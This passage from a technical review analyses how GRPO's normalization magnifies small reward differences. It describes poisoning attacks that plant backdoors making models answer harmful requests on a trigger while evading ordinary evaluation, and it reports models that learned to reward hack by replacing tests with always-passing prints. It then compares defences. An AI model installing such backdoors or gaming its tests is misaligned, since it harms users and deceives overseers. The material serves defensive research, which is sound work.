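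The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. The chance of learning was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. With the number of attempts held constant, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 3 of 10 with groups of 64, because larger groups concentrate the successes in fewer groups.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain this by saying that a second winner adds little to a group that already points toward the new action. The mean-only formula does not quite support that, because with few winners in a large group, a second one nearly doubles the group's push toward the action. An optimizer that rescales its steps, as AdamW does, would weaken this difference and may account for the result. Their switch was also a useful action that earned a full point, so the threshold of 35 may not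 carry over to a bonus of 0.01. Still, a behaviour too rare to take off in a short run can take off in a longer one. None of 30 runs had learned one of the switches, but it appeared in 15 of 20 runs with four to eight times as much training.

The growth with √(G−1) also applies only to a fixed bonus. In the diversity example of Gao and colleagues, the bonus depends on the other responses in the group, and training settles at a balance between two answers. Division lowers the favoured answer's share from 0.875 to 0.686 for groups of four and from 0.792 to 0.713 for groups of eight, but barely changes it for groups of six (0.813 without division, 0.814 with it).

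### When division reverses the outcome

Dividing by the group spread changes how much each group counts, which can change what the model learns overall. Suppose one response in every group of eight shows the target behaviour. On 80% of prompts, the behaviour lowers the score by 0.2 even with the bonus, and the group spread is 0.5. On the other 20%, the clean rewards are tied and the behaviour adds 0.01.

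| | 80% of prompts | 20% of prompts | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only GRPO | −0.20 | +0.01 | −0.158 |
| GRPO | −0.40 | +3.02 | +0.285 |

GRPO trains the model toward the behaviour, even though the reward penalizes it on four prompts in five by 20 times the bonus, whereas mean-only GRPO trains the model away from it. Batch-level scaling would keep the negative sign of the mean-only result, because it divides both columns by the same number.

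For a single prompt, large groups do not cause this kind of reversal. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models in multi-turn social settings, proves that GRPO's average update approaches the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by a positive constant, with an error that shrinks as 1/G. The constant differs between prompts, and in the example it differs enough to decide the outcome.

With these numbers, GRPO starts to favour the behaviour once 12% of groups are tied, whereas mean-only GRPO would need 95%. But the reversal depends on the other scores in those groups being nearly identical. If the other scores in the 20% of groups that are tied had a spread of just 0.0053, about half the bonus, the average gap would fall to zero. An ε of 0.003 would also bring it to zero.

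The pressure also persists as the behaviour spreads. If q is the same on both kinds of prompt and x = q(1−q), the tied groups contribute 0.2√x to the average push and the others contribute −0.32x. Since x is never more than 1/4, √x is at least 2x, so the total stays positive until every response shows the behaviour, when it reaches zero. A model that always shows the behaviour scores 0.158 lower on average than one that never does.

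In reward hacking, the given reward rises while the clean reward falls. Here both fall, so the problem would be visible in the log as a falling average reward.

The example assumes that a push on one prompt carries over fully to the others. If the model could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it might learn the behaviour only where the scores are tied, and lose nothing on the other 80%. But carry-over can be strong. In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the new tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching to it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. In contrast, the mathematics prompts used by Ge and colleagues hardly affected one another early in training. A fixed phrase or a formatting habit is probably closer to the tool example, since it looks the same on every prompt.

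### What to log in a real run

Standard training logs are poorly suited to finding tied groups. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the GRPO documentation for its TRL training library, lists two relevant metrics: the share of samples whose group has a spread of exactly zero, and the standard deviation of rewards over the whole batch. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which covers GRPO for image generators, lists the share of zero-spread groups and the average group spread, and recommends treating a falling average as an early warning that rewards have saturated.

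In the two-prompt example, none of these would reveal the problem. The bonus of 0.01 breaks the ties in the 20% of groups that had a spread of zero, so the logged share of zero-spread groups drops from 20% to 0% and the run looks healthier. The average group spread rises only from 0.400 to 0.401.

The batch-wide standard deviation is even less informative, because most of it can come from differences between prompts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that, for rewards that give points for meeting a list of criteria, differences within groups made up 9% to 17% of the reward variance on medical prompts and 10% to 20% on science prompts, depending on the group size. If the rewards within every group in such a batch became nearly equal, the logged standard deviation would fall by only about a tenth or less.

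A more useful log records each group's spread and compares it with S, the standard deviation over the batch after subtracting each group's mean. In the example, S is 0.45 and the tied groups have a spread of 0.0033, less than a hundredth of S. Every group with nonzero spread has the same total of squared advantages in GRPO, so the share of these groups below such a threshold shows how much of the update comes from tiny differences. Here that share is 20%. In mean-only GRPO, the same groups would supply about 0.001% of the update.

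If the reward has several parts, the second thing to log is each part's share of the spread. For part R_k of the total reward R, the share in a group is

$$h_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_k, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The shares add up to 1, though a part that opposes the others can have a negative share. Ichihara and colleagues prove the closely related result that, for large groups, the correlation between a reward part and the advantage equals the part's covariance with the total reward, divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the parts are uncorrelated, the square of that correlation is h_k.

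The shares have to be computed in each group and then averaged. Suppose the bonus of 0.01 applies to every prompt in the example. Its variance is only 0.005% of the average group's variance, but its average share is about 20%, because the bonus accounts for all of the spread in the tied groups. Wang points out that such a monitor would have been easy to add to the ALFWorld runs, since the reward terms enter separately.

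Developers can't log the share of a flaw inside a single scorer, such as a preference for dark images, because the flaw is not a separate term. If they suspect a particular feature, they can still measure it in each response and compare the average advantage of responses with and without it. This comparison is most informative when they split the groups by spread. If the gap in average advantage is large only in the narrowest groups, dividing by the spread is magnifying a small preference. If the gap is also large in wide groups, the scorer's preference is strong, and mean-only GRPO would learn the feature too.

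## Planted rewards: what the attack experiments show

An attacker can corrupt GRPO training through the scorer, the prompts or the responses. Two published attacks do not tamper with the scorer. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added poisoned prompts to ordinary training sets. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually pass-or-fail checks.) *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies training shared by several parties, one of which contributes poisoned responses.

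| | Guo and colleagues | Blagoev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplied | 200 prompts, about 2% of the training set | a quarter of all responses |
| Scores | pass or fail | pass or fail |
| Group size | 8 | 12 |
| Models | five, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters |
| Tasks | mathematics, science, programming | mathematics, and mathematics solved with code |
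| Main measure | share of harmful requests that the model answers when a trigger is present | share of honest participants' responses that show the planted behaviour |

### Poisoned prompts

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Guo and colleagues wanted a model that answers harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuses them otherwise. On the poisoned prompts, a response could pass the verifier only if it also complied with a harmful request, and a refusal scored 0. The verifier checked the answers correctly but did not check for harm. Compared with a scorer that judged the whole response, the corrupted difference in favour of compliance was about a full point.

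The corruption differs within any group that contains both compliance and refusal. The clean rewards differ too, since a scorer that counted harm would rate the refusals higher, but the actual scores don't reflect that difference. The formula for the gap therefore predicts an advantage gap of 2 to 3 in a mixed group of eight with normalization, and of 1 in mean-only GRPO. The model should learn to comply under both methods, and the push toward compliance should fade as it becomes universal.

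The attack worked on all five models. Averaged over models and tasks, the success rate rose from 13.9% before training to 69.0% after training on the poisoned mixture. That rise of 55.1 percentage points is well short of the average 73% increase that the paper reports. The measure is also generous, because a request counts as a success if any of eight sampled answers is harmful. The 13.9% baseline appears to have been measured without the trigger, which had some effect even before training. On three safety benchmarks, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered an average of 14.0% of harmful requests without the trigger and 23.5% with it. After training, it answered 65.2% with the trigger.

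That early 23.5% matters because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that some responses already show. Guo and colleagues also chose prompts on which other models' results varied most, which for pass-or-fail scores means prompts those models passed about half the time. Without this selection, the average success rate on the three benchmarks fell from 65.2% to 48.0%. The formula predicts such a drop, since groups with equal scores contribute nothing. During training, the spread of rewards on the poisoned prompts fell while harmful behaviour rose, as expected when groups that start with a near-even split of scores end up with equal scores.

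The clean prompts did not dilute the attack. Training on the 200 poisoned prompts alone gave an average success rate of 67.5%, about the same as training on the mixture, even though 200 prompts produce only 1,000 groups over five passes through the data. Clean prompts form their own groups, so their scores never enter a poisoned group's mean or spread. They also lack the trigger, so they can't teach the model to refuse when it appears. The effect carried over to new kinds of harmful request. On tests of harmful agent tasks and risky code, the success rate for Qwen2.5-3B rose from 21.7% to 81.9%.

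Ordinary evaluation would have missed the backdoor. Task accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of clean training for every model and task, and safety without the trigger stayed within 0.6 points. Guo and colleagues did not train with mean-only GRPO, so the prediction that it would also learn the backdoor is untested.

### Poisoned responses

In the shared training that Blagoev and colleagues studied, participants generated responses, exchanged them as text and updated their own copies of the model. One participant in four was malicious. Its responses reached the correct answer and legitimately received a reward of 1, but they also contained an irrelevant phrase, a false equation or a call to an outside code library, or were needlessly long.

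The scorer pays nothing for these additions. They gain because GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so a correct answer raises the probability of everything written on the way to it. In a group of twelve with three malicious responses, the gap in their favour depends on how many of the nine honest responses are also correct:

| Correct honest responses | Average gap, GRPO | Average gap, mean-only GRPO |
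|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| 3 of 9 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

The attack should therefore work best on a weak model and become less effective as the model improves, with or without the division. Blagoev and colleagues reached the same conclusion by simulating honest responses of varying quality, and their training runs partly support it. With the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the phrase appeared in almost all honest responses within 40 updates, the false equation in about 90% and the code library in just over 50%, while the length attack more than doubled response length. On the 3-billion-parameter models, most attacks took longer to succeed, but the length attack was stronger.

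Ordinary GRPO cannot reinforce a phrase that the model never writes, but here the attacker supplies the phrase, so every group contains responses with and without it from the first update. The usual argument that updates from irrelevant features cancel on average also fails, because it assumes that the model being trained wrote the responses.

If all honest responses fail, c poisoned responses in a group of G give GRPO a push of √(c(G−c))/G, the same as c honest passes would. The push peaks when half the group is poisoned. With three poisoned responses in twelve it is 87% of its maximum, and with one in twelve it is 55%. For mean-only GRPO the figures are 75% and 31%, so dividing by the standard deviation makes a small attacker relatively more effective. Even so, the phrase attack failed when the malicious share of each group was very low. The success of the false-equation attack, in which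 a participant supplied all the responses to some prompts, hardly depended on the malicious share.

A penalty for drifting from the original model barely slowed the phrase attack. Blagoev and colleagues also had a 14-billion-parameter judge set the score of any suspicious response to 0, which stopped the phrase and code attacks completely. The false equation spread until about update 50, and then the honest models unlearned it, as the formula predicts when the planted behaviour earns less than its alternatives. The judge did not stop the length attack, and it accepted only about 75% of a set of good honest solutions.

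### Poisoned preference data

Neither attack corrupts a learned reward model. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that GRPO is essentially robust to poisoned preference data because it scores responses with a rule, so no outside preference labels enter training. They did not run GRPO. They mention the attack by Blagoev and colleagues but exclude it because they assume that a trusted party runs the training.

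The conclusion holds when training uses only a rule to score responses, but GRPO does not require one. DeepSeek introduced the method with a learned reward model, though a rule produced that model's labels. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* trained with GRPO on scores from a learned Bradley–Terry reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) ran Dr. GRPO against reward models trained on sampled preference datasets. An attacker who can alter such a dataset can alter the scores that reach the advantage formula. The robustness comes from the choice of scorer, and the attack by Guo and colleagues shows that the prompts can still be poisoned when the scorer is rule-based.

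Sanderson and colleagues ran experiments with PPO that give some idea of what to expect. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning that precedes reinforcement learning and the preference data for the reward model. The fine-tuning backdoor worked on over 90% of triggered prompts at first but almost never after PPO with a clean reward model. Reversing 5% of the preference pairs without poisoning fine-tuning also had almost no effect. Together, the two attacks succeeded on the larger models but not on Qwen3 1.7B.

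This pattern again fits the rule that a reward reinforces only what the model already does. The poisoned fine-tuning taught the model to comply with requests containing the trigger, and the poisoned reward model then kept the behaviour from disappearing. The same would hold in GRPO.

Dividing by the spread should matter less for such a backdoor than for a planted preference for something harmless, such as a turn of phrase. A reward model trained for harmlessness scores refusals well above harmful answers, and the planted reward has to outweigh that gap. On a single prompt, the division cannot change which of the two is larger, so GRPO and mean-only GRPO should need about the same amount of poisoning to turn the update toward harmful answers. A harmless planted preference has no such gap to overcome, so GRPO could magnify it in nearly tied groups.

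*SilentCall* (2026) puts the corrupted reward directly in GRPO. It assumes that an attacker controls training and wants an agent to make a hidden tool call. After poisoned fine-tuning, an optional GRPO phase uses five reward terms, one of which rewards the hidden call on poisoned examples. Fine-tuning alone was enough for the attack, so we cannot tell from the GRPO phase whether a planted term could install the behaviour by itself. If every response in a group already makes the call, the term adds the same amount to each reward and cancels.

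### Runs that come close to the missing experiment

These attacks do not isolate the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation. The most informative test would be to plant a small bonus in a graded scorer and compare training runs that differ only in how they scale the advantages. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but the search was limited.

When a verifier flaw gives wrong answers the full reward, the choice of normalization can make little difference. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started from models that produced both correct answers and wrong answers that a flawed verifier accepts. After GRPO on 40 groups of eight responses, the share of accepted answers rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern. The verifier gave correct answers and accepted wrong answers the same score,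 so they received the same advantage within a group.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the closest comparison of normalizations under a corrupted scorer in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with a weak test that accepts solutions that alter the problem. About a quarter of the responses were hacks when training started. In one design, they used a reliable checker to audit a random 28% of accepted responses and gave each detected hack a score of −5.94, large enough to make up for the hacks the audit missed. After 40 steps, 0.82% of responses were hacks without division by the group's standard deviation and 19.06% were hacks with it, each in a single run.

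This result comes from the extreme score of −5.94, which inflates the group spread, rather than from magnification of the corruption. In a group of eight, the caught hack's advantage cannot go below −2.47, and the other seven responses, including hacks that the audit missed, get nearly equal positive advantages. In another design, which audited whole groups and used a milder penalty of −0.8, hacking nearly disappeared in all three seeds with or without dividing by the spread, although correctness in late training was 4 to 11 points higher without it. The division weakened the oversized correction of −5.94, but the experiment does not show whether it also magnifies a small planted bonus.

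*AlphaBet* (2026) provides the other half of the missing experiment, with paired runs that differ only in the division but use clean scores and no planted reward. It trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events under two scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. Under both, the division gradually made the stated probabilities too extreme, while the share of correct top choices stayed about the same. This extends the result of Bereket and Leskovec to another model and a second scoring rule.

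Wang's design is the closest to what is needed, but its bonus also made the model fail more often. A planted preference for a harmless feature would not do that.

Corrupting every response in a group the same way can still shift their rewards by different amounts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* changed test scores for whole groups but kept a penalty of −0.25 for responses without code. Suppose 15 programs score 0 and one response has no code. Inverting the test results raises the 15 scores to 1 and leaves the last at −0.25. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this change, because the group has only two distinct scores both before and after, but in mean-only GRPO the gap between the advantages grows from 0.25 to 1.25.

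### An experiment that would settle the matter

The experiment would start with one graded reward model and add a bonus δ to the reward of every response that shows a harmless feature, such as a particular closing phrase. The untrained model should already produce the feature occasionally, so that some groups contain responses both with and without it. The feature should not affect quality, so that the clean reward does not oppose the bonus. Separate runs would use GRPO, mean-only GRPO and batch-level scaling, with the same prompts, the same ε and several sizes of δ, including zero.

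The formula predicts how the results should differ. Suppose half the groups of eight have a clean spread of 0.01 and half have a spread of 0.5, and one response in each group shows the feature. The average advantage gap in favour of the feature would be:

| Bonus δ | GRPO, narrow groups | GRPO, wide groups | GRPO, average | Batch-level scaling | Mean-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.0028 | 0.001 |
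| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.028 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.89 | 0.20 | 1.55 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3.02 | 1.67 | 2.35 | 2.07 | 1 |

GRPO's average gap is 17 times the gap under batch-level scaling at δ = 0.01, but only 1.14 times at δ = 1. The attacks by Guo and colleagues and by Blagoev and colleagues involve score differences of up to a full point, so they belong near the bottom row, where the choice of scaling should make little difference.

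The comparison between GRPO and batch-level scaling matters most, because both put the advantages on a similar overall scale. Mean-only GRPO would need a matched learning rate and drift penalty, or a smaller average update could be mistaken for protection. Each setting would need several seeds, since a rare feature may spread in one run and not in another. A second set of runs should give the same bonus to random responses, to distinguish the effect of a consistent preference from the effect of added noise.

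Researchers would then measure how often the feature appears, along with the clean reward and the spread of rewards within each group. If the feature becomes more common at δ = 0.01 under GRPO but not under batch-level scaling, and the pressure toward it comes mainly from groups with a narrow spread, the division is magnifying the planted bonus. If it becomes equally common under both, the bonus is strong enough to promote the feature without the division. If it doesn't become more common under either, nearly tied groups may be too rare, or the reward model's own score differences within those groups may be larger than the bonus.

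## Other ways to scale the advantage, compared

A trainer can change the divisor in GRPO without changing the scorer. The table compares six scaling rules on three groups of eight responses. In the tied group, all responses score the same except one that has the 0.01 bonus. In the lone-success group, one right answer scores 1 and seven wrong answers score 0. The spread group has four right answers and four wrong ones. Each entry is the advantage of the highest-scoring response, with ε set to zero.

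| Rule | Tied group, response with the bonus | Lone-success group, right answer | Spread group, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group spread s (GRPO) | 2.65 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| No division (mean-only GRPO) | 0.009 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Divide by a batch-level S of 0.5 | 0.018 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Divide by s + 0.1 | 0.085 | 2.03 | 0.83 |
| Divide by s, but never by less than 0.1 | 0.088 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
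| Skip groups with s below 0.01 | 0 | 2.65 | 1.00 |

Within any one batch, mean-only GRPO and batch-level scaling differ by a constant factor, so they give the bonus the same weight relative to the right answers. That factor changes only from batch to batch, as S changes.

Every rule that shrinks the bonus shrinks a real improvement of 0.01 just as much. If a reward model compresses real differences into a narrow range, only GRPO restores them, and the policy learns little or nothing from the group under the other five rules. Each rule also has its own drawback.

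Mean-only GRPO lacks standard GRPO's protection against reward scales that differ between prompts. Batch-level scaling depends on which other prompts are in the batch. If only one group in 64 is like the spread group and the answers in the rest are tied apart from a bonus, S falls to 0.063 and the bonus produces an advantage of 0.14 instead of 0.018. Conversely, in a batch of eight spread groups, a single wrong answer that scores 100 raises S to about 12 and shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers from 2 to 0.09 in all eight groups, whereas GRPO would limit the damage to that answer's group.

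Adding 0.1 to the spread also reduces the advantages of the right answers in the other two groups, while using 0.1 as a minimum leaves them unchanged. When the spread is below that minimum, the rule is equivalent to mean-only GRPO with a fixed gain of 10. In both versions, the constant has to suit the range of the scores.

Skipping narrow groups wastes the responses already sampled for them, and it makes the advantage jump at the threshold. If the threshold is a standard deviation of 0.01 and one response in eight gets a bonus of 0.030, the group falls just below the threshold and is skipped. Raising the bonus to 0.031 puts the group just above the threshold, and the response gets the full advantage of 2.65.

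### What training libraries do by default

Two widely used open-source libraries divide by the group spread unless the user turns the division off. In TRL, the `scale_rewards` setting defaults to "group" and can also be "batch" or "none". Hugging Face warns that without scaling, the size of the updates depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards. These defaults come from documentation written when version 1.6.0 was the latest stable release, and later releases may differ. TRL's `epsilon` parameter, 0.2 by default, is the clipping limit, not the stabilizing constant.

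The verl library, first released by ByteDance, adds an ε of 10⁻⁶ to the sample standard deviation, so the response with the bonus in the tied group gets an advantage of 2.47. Setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false gives mean-only GRPO. ε is also a function argument, and passing 0.1 gives the additive floor from the table.

Other libraries make more of the normalization configurable. inclusionAI's *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)*, part of the documentation for its AReaL library, describes separate settings for the mean and the standard deviation, each of which can apply to the group, the batch or not at all. ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module* documents an ε of 10⁻⁶ and an optional `std_threshold` that is off by default.

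| Library | Default scaling in GRPO | Stabilizing constant | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | group spread | no setting listed | batch, none |
| verl | group spread (divisor G − 1) | 10⁻⁶ | none; batch through a separate method |
| Trinity | GRPO advantage | 10⁻⁶ | optional threshold on the standard deviation |
| AReaL, Dr. GRPO | none | not listed | group, batch |

By default, TRL adds the weighted parts of a reward with several parts and then normalizes the sum. The same procedure let a 1% bonus dominate in ALFWorld. TRL's `normalize_then_sum` option instead normalizes each part before adding them, as GDPO does.

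### Batch-level scaling in practice

The batch option in verl is the baseline version of REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method without a value network. The code subtracts each group's mean, copies the result to every token of the response, and then standardizes over all response tokens in the batch. Long responses therefore count more in S than short ones. Standardizing also subtracts the average over all tokens, which may not be zero when responses differ in length. If wrong answers are longer than right ones, that average is negative, and every response in an exactly tied group receives a small positive advantage.

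The results for batch-level scaling vary with the scorer. With the clean pass-or-fail scores used by Ge and colleagues, it finished 1.1 to 2.6 points behind division by the group spread. In ALFWorld, where the model could exploit the small prediction bonus, it ended with a success rate of 48.4%, compared with 1.0% for GRPO. The Lite PPO study recommends combining a group mean with a batch standard deviation, which, according to Hugging Face, the study showed makes reward shaping more robust. None of these experiments tests a planted bonus.

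### A floor of 0.1, applied to something else

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, use a minimum of 0.1 for a standard deviation other than that of the rewards. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems and gave the models write access to the tests. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. In all five random seeds, both models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving problems, and finally learned to replace the tests with print statements that always pass.

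To counter this, Wu and Tang measure how strongly a model's internal activations point in a direction that they associate with taking shortcuts. They found the direction by comparing pairs of ordinary sentences that differ only in that idea. Hidden-state scores s_i along this direction become a penalty, which they subtract from the reward before GRPO normalizes it:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\ 0.1)}, \qquad r'_i = r_i - \alpha\,\max(z_i, 0)$$

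Here σ_s is the standard deviation of the group's shortcut scores, and α is 2 in the main experiments. The minimum keeps small differences from producing a large z_i when the scores are nearly equal. If one response in a group of eight has a shortcut score 0.01 above the others, its penalty would be 5.3 without the minimum, which is more than the whole reward for a correct program, and 0.175 with it.

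The reward itself still goes through ordinary GRPO, which can undo the protection. If all eight programs earn the same reward, the penalty of 0.175 is the only difference in the group, and dividing by the spread turns it into an advantage of −2.65. The minimum therefore works only in groups whose rewards already differ. Wu and Tang report that their method suppresses hacking more robustly than editing the activations while the model writes, but that comparison does not test a floor on the reward spread, and nobody seems to have published a test of such a floor under corrupted scores.

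### SignCert-PO: how easily an advantage changes sign

The size of a response's advantage doesn't determine how reliable it is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes SignCert-PO, which is meant to distinguish reliable advantages from unreliable ones by measuring how far the reward model would have to change before the advantage switched sign.

Most reward models end in a linear layer, the head. The rest of the network turns a response into a vector of features h_j, and the score is v·h_j plus a constant, where v is the head's weight vector. If h̄ is the group's average feature vector, the mean-only advantage is A_j = v·(h_j − h̄). Moving v by a distance of at most ζ can change this by at most ζ‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest move that flips the sign, which the researchers call the certified sign-preservation radius, is therefore

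$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage by the worst value it could take within the distance ζ:

$$\tilde A_j = A_j\left(1 - \frac{\zeta}{\Delta_j}\right) = A_j - \operatorname{sign}(A_j)\,\zeta\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$$

If ζ is 0.1 and a response has an advantage of 0.2, the advantage falls to 0.1 when the response's features lie a distance of 1 from the group's average. At a distance of 4, it becomes −0.2, and training pushes against a response that the reward model scored above average. The trainer sets ζ to a chosen quantile of the radii in the batch, so at the 0.4 quantile used to compare group sizes, the update reverses for 40% of responses.

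The researchers tested the method with a stand-in for human preferences. A strong "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, a smaller reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained on the smaller model's scores. The gold model then compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won:

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | Best of three other defences | SignCert-PO |
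|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On the instruction-following task, Dr. GRPO made both models worse than before training, while SignCert-PO improved them. The gain was largest with the smallest reward model and with the least preference data (116,000 pairs). On summaries with the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain over Dr. GRPO was within the variation between seeds. The researchers tuned every method on the gold model's win rate, which is also the final measure, so all the numbers are somewhat optimistic. With the weakest penalty for drifting from the original model, the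 gold reward collapsed under both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO.

The method assumes that the reward model's errors resemble a small shift of the head in an arbitrary direction. When the researchers tested this by perturbing all the reward model's parameters, the radius still predicted which signs stayed the same, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also acknowledge that the radius does not account for errors in the size of a score. One wildly wrong score moves the group mean and can flip the signs of the other responses' advantages.

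Small reward differences are not automatically fragile under this measure. Since A_j is the product of v and h_j − h̄, the radius can also be written as

$$\Delta_j = \lVert v\rVert\,|\cos\varphi_j|$$

where φ_j is the angle between the head and the response's deviation from the group. Only the direction of the deviation counts, not its length. In a nearly tied group, two responses that differ in many ways the head ignores have a small radius, and SignCert-PO discounts or reverses their advantages. That is useful against accidental preferences.

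A planted preference can have a large radius. If an attacker poisons the preference data until the head relies heavily on some phrase, responses with the phrase deviate in the head's direction and keep most of their advantage. The researchers cite a similar weakness in ensembles of reward models, which still reward a spurious feature when all members agree on it. If code outside the reward model adds the bonus, the bonus appears in neither v nor h_j, and the radius does not reflect it. However, SignCert-PO starts from the mean-only advantage, so it never magnifies a small bonus.

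### RoVR-GSPO: limiting one extreme score

RoVR-GSPO, the method in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), targets the opposite kind of corruption, in which a single extreme score inflates the group spread until the differences among the other responses' advantages nearly vanish.

It computes the advantage in two steps. The first replaces the mean with a robust reference point θ. The code divides the group into blocks, finds a centre for each block that limits the pull of any one score, and combines the centres with a corrected median. The second step compresses each distance from the reference, u, with a function that can never exceed κ:

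$$\chi(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{\chi(r_i - \theta)}{\sqrt{s_{\min}^2 + \frac1G\sum_j \chi(r_j-\theta)^2}}$$

In the experiments, κ is 1 and s_min is 0.001. Making only the reference robust would not help, because the spread would still include the extreme reward's full distance from it. Li and colleagues prove this and confirm it in their data.

The spread group shows what compression adds. Let the scorer give one of the four wrong answers a score of 10, and treat the eight responses as a single block:

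| Response | GRPO, clean scores | GRPO, corrupted | RoVR-GSPO, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right answers | +1.00 | −0.24 | +0.40 |
| Wrong answer scored 10 | −1.00 | +2.62 | +1.85 |
| Three other wrong answers | −1.00 | −0.56 | −1.15 |

Compression restores most of the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers, raising it from 0.32 to 1.54, and the right answers have positive advantages again. The corrupted answer still has the largest advantage.

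Li and colleagues tested contamination on saved scores, without any training. They took 5,000 groups of 16 responses scored by the reward model InternLM2 and shifted one score in each group by 0.5 to 16 standard deviations of all the saved scores. At the largest shift, ordinary normalization kept 3.6% of the clean differences among the other 15 responses, a robust reference without compression kept 3.5%, and the full method kept 52%. The full method still loses about half of the differences because κ is about six times the typical group spread of 0.165, which leaves the compressed outlier large. A smaller κ would shrink the outlier further but would also compress real differences.

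Even the smallest shift in this test, about 0.58 points, was more than three times the typical group spread. The test therefore covers extreme errors but not small ones in nearly tied groups, where the method offers almost no protection. With one block, and apart from the effect of s_min, the method's advantages sum to zero and have a root mean square of 1, so a group with only two distinct scores gets the same advantages as in GRPO. In the tied group, s_min lowers the advantage of the response with the 0.01 bonus only from 2.65 to 2.53.

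The guarantee for the reference point assumes that corruption affects a minority of blocks and a minority of scores within each usable block. Protecting against both kinds of corruption at once requires at least nine responses, so a group of eight is one too few. A behaviour that half the group shows would violate the assumption in any case.

In training runs with no added contamination, RoVR-GSPO raised average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.3 to 4.0 points over its parent method GSPO, depending on the model and scorer. GSPO clips one probability ratio per response instead of one per token. RoVR-GSPO changes the rewards and also averages the token ratios more robustly. The reward change accounted for less than half of the gain. Where the gain was 4.0 points, the reward change alone added 1.0 point and the ratio change alone added 2.2. Each result is an average of three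 runs.

### STAR-GRPO: a second score for every response

If a scorer overrates one response, GRPO also lowers the advantages of the others, because the group mean rises. Reducing the weight of the suspicious response after normalization doesn't correct the other advantages. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the weight before normalization.

The method scores each response twice, once with the training scorer and once with an anchor, a second assessment of the same response. The difference D_i between the two gives a reliability between 0 and 1:

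$$w_i = \exp\!\big(-\lambda\,[\,(D_i - m)/\sigma_D - t\,]_+\big)$$

Here m and σ_D are the usual difference and its scale, t is a threshold, and the bracket counts only positive values. A response loses weight only when the training scorer rates it much higher than the anchor does. The method then uses the reliabilities as weights in a robust estimate of each group's centre, and uses one scale for the whole batch. It multiplies the advantages by the reliabilities again, which keeps every advantage within ±w_i. If a group's average reliability is low, its whole update shrinks.

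Suppose the second score exposes the response with the bonus in the tied group, and its reliability is 0.01. Tian and colleagues derive the advantages under three procedures:

| Where the reliability enters | Response with the bonus | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary GRPO normalization | +0.026 | −0.38 |
| In a weighted mean and standard deviation | +0.26 | −0.038 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.01 | at most 0.0014 in size |

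Weighting after normalization silences the response with the bonus but still pushes down the seven clean ones at full strength.

In the first experiment, a careless setup passed the policy's token numbers straight to the reward model, which numbers its tokens differently. GRPO raised the resulting faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6, while responses grew to the 2,048-token limit by step 235. STAR-GRPO trained on the score of the correctly decoded text, using the faulty score only to compute reliability, and raised the correct score from 3.1 to 4.9. This is weak evidence about the reliability weights, because training on the correct score gives no incentive to exploit the faulty one, and the average reliability never fell below 0.98.

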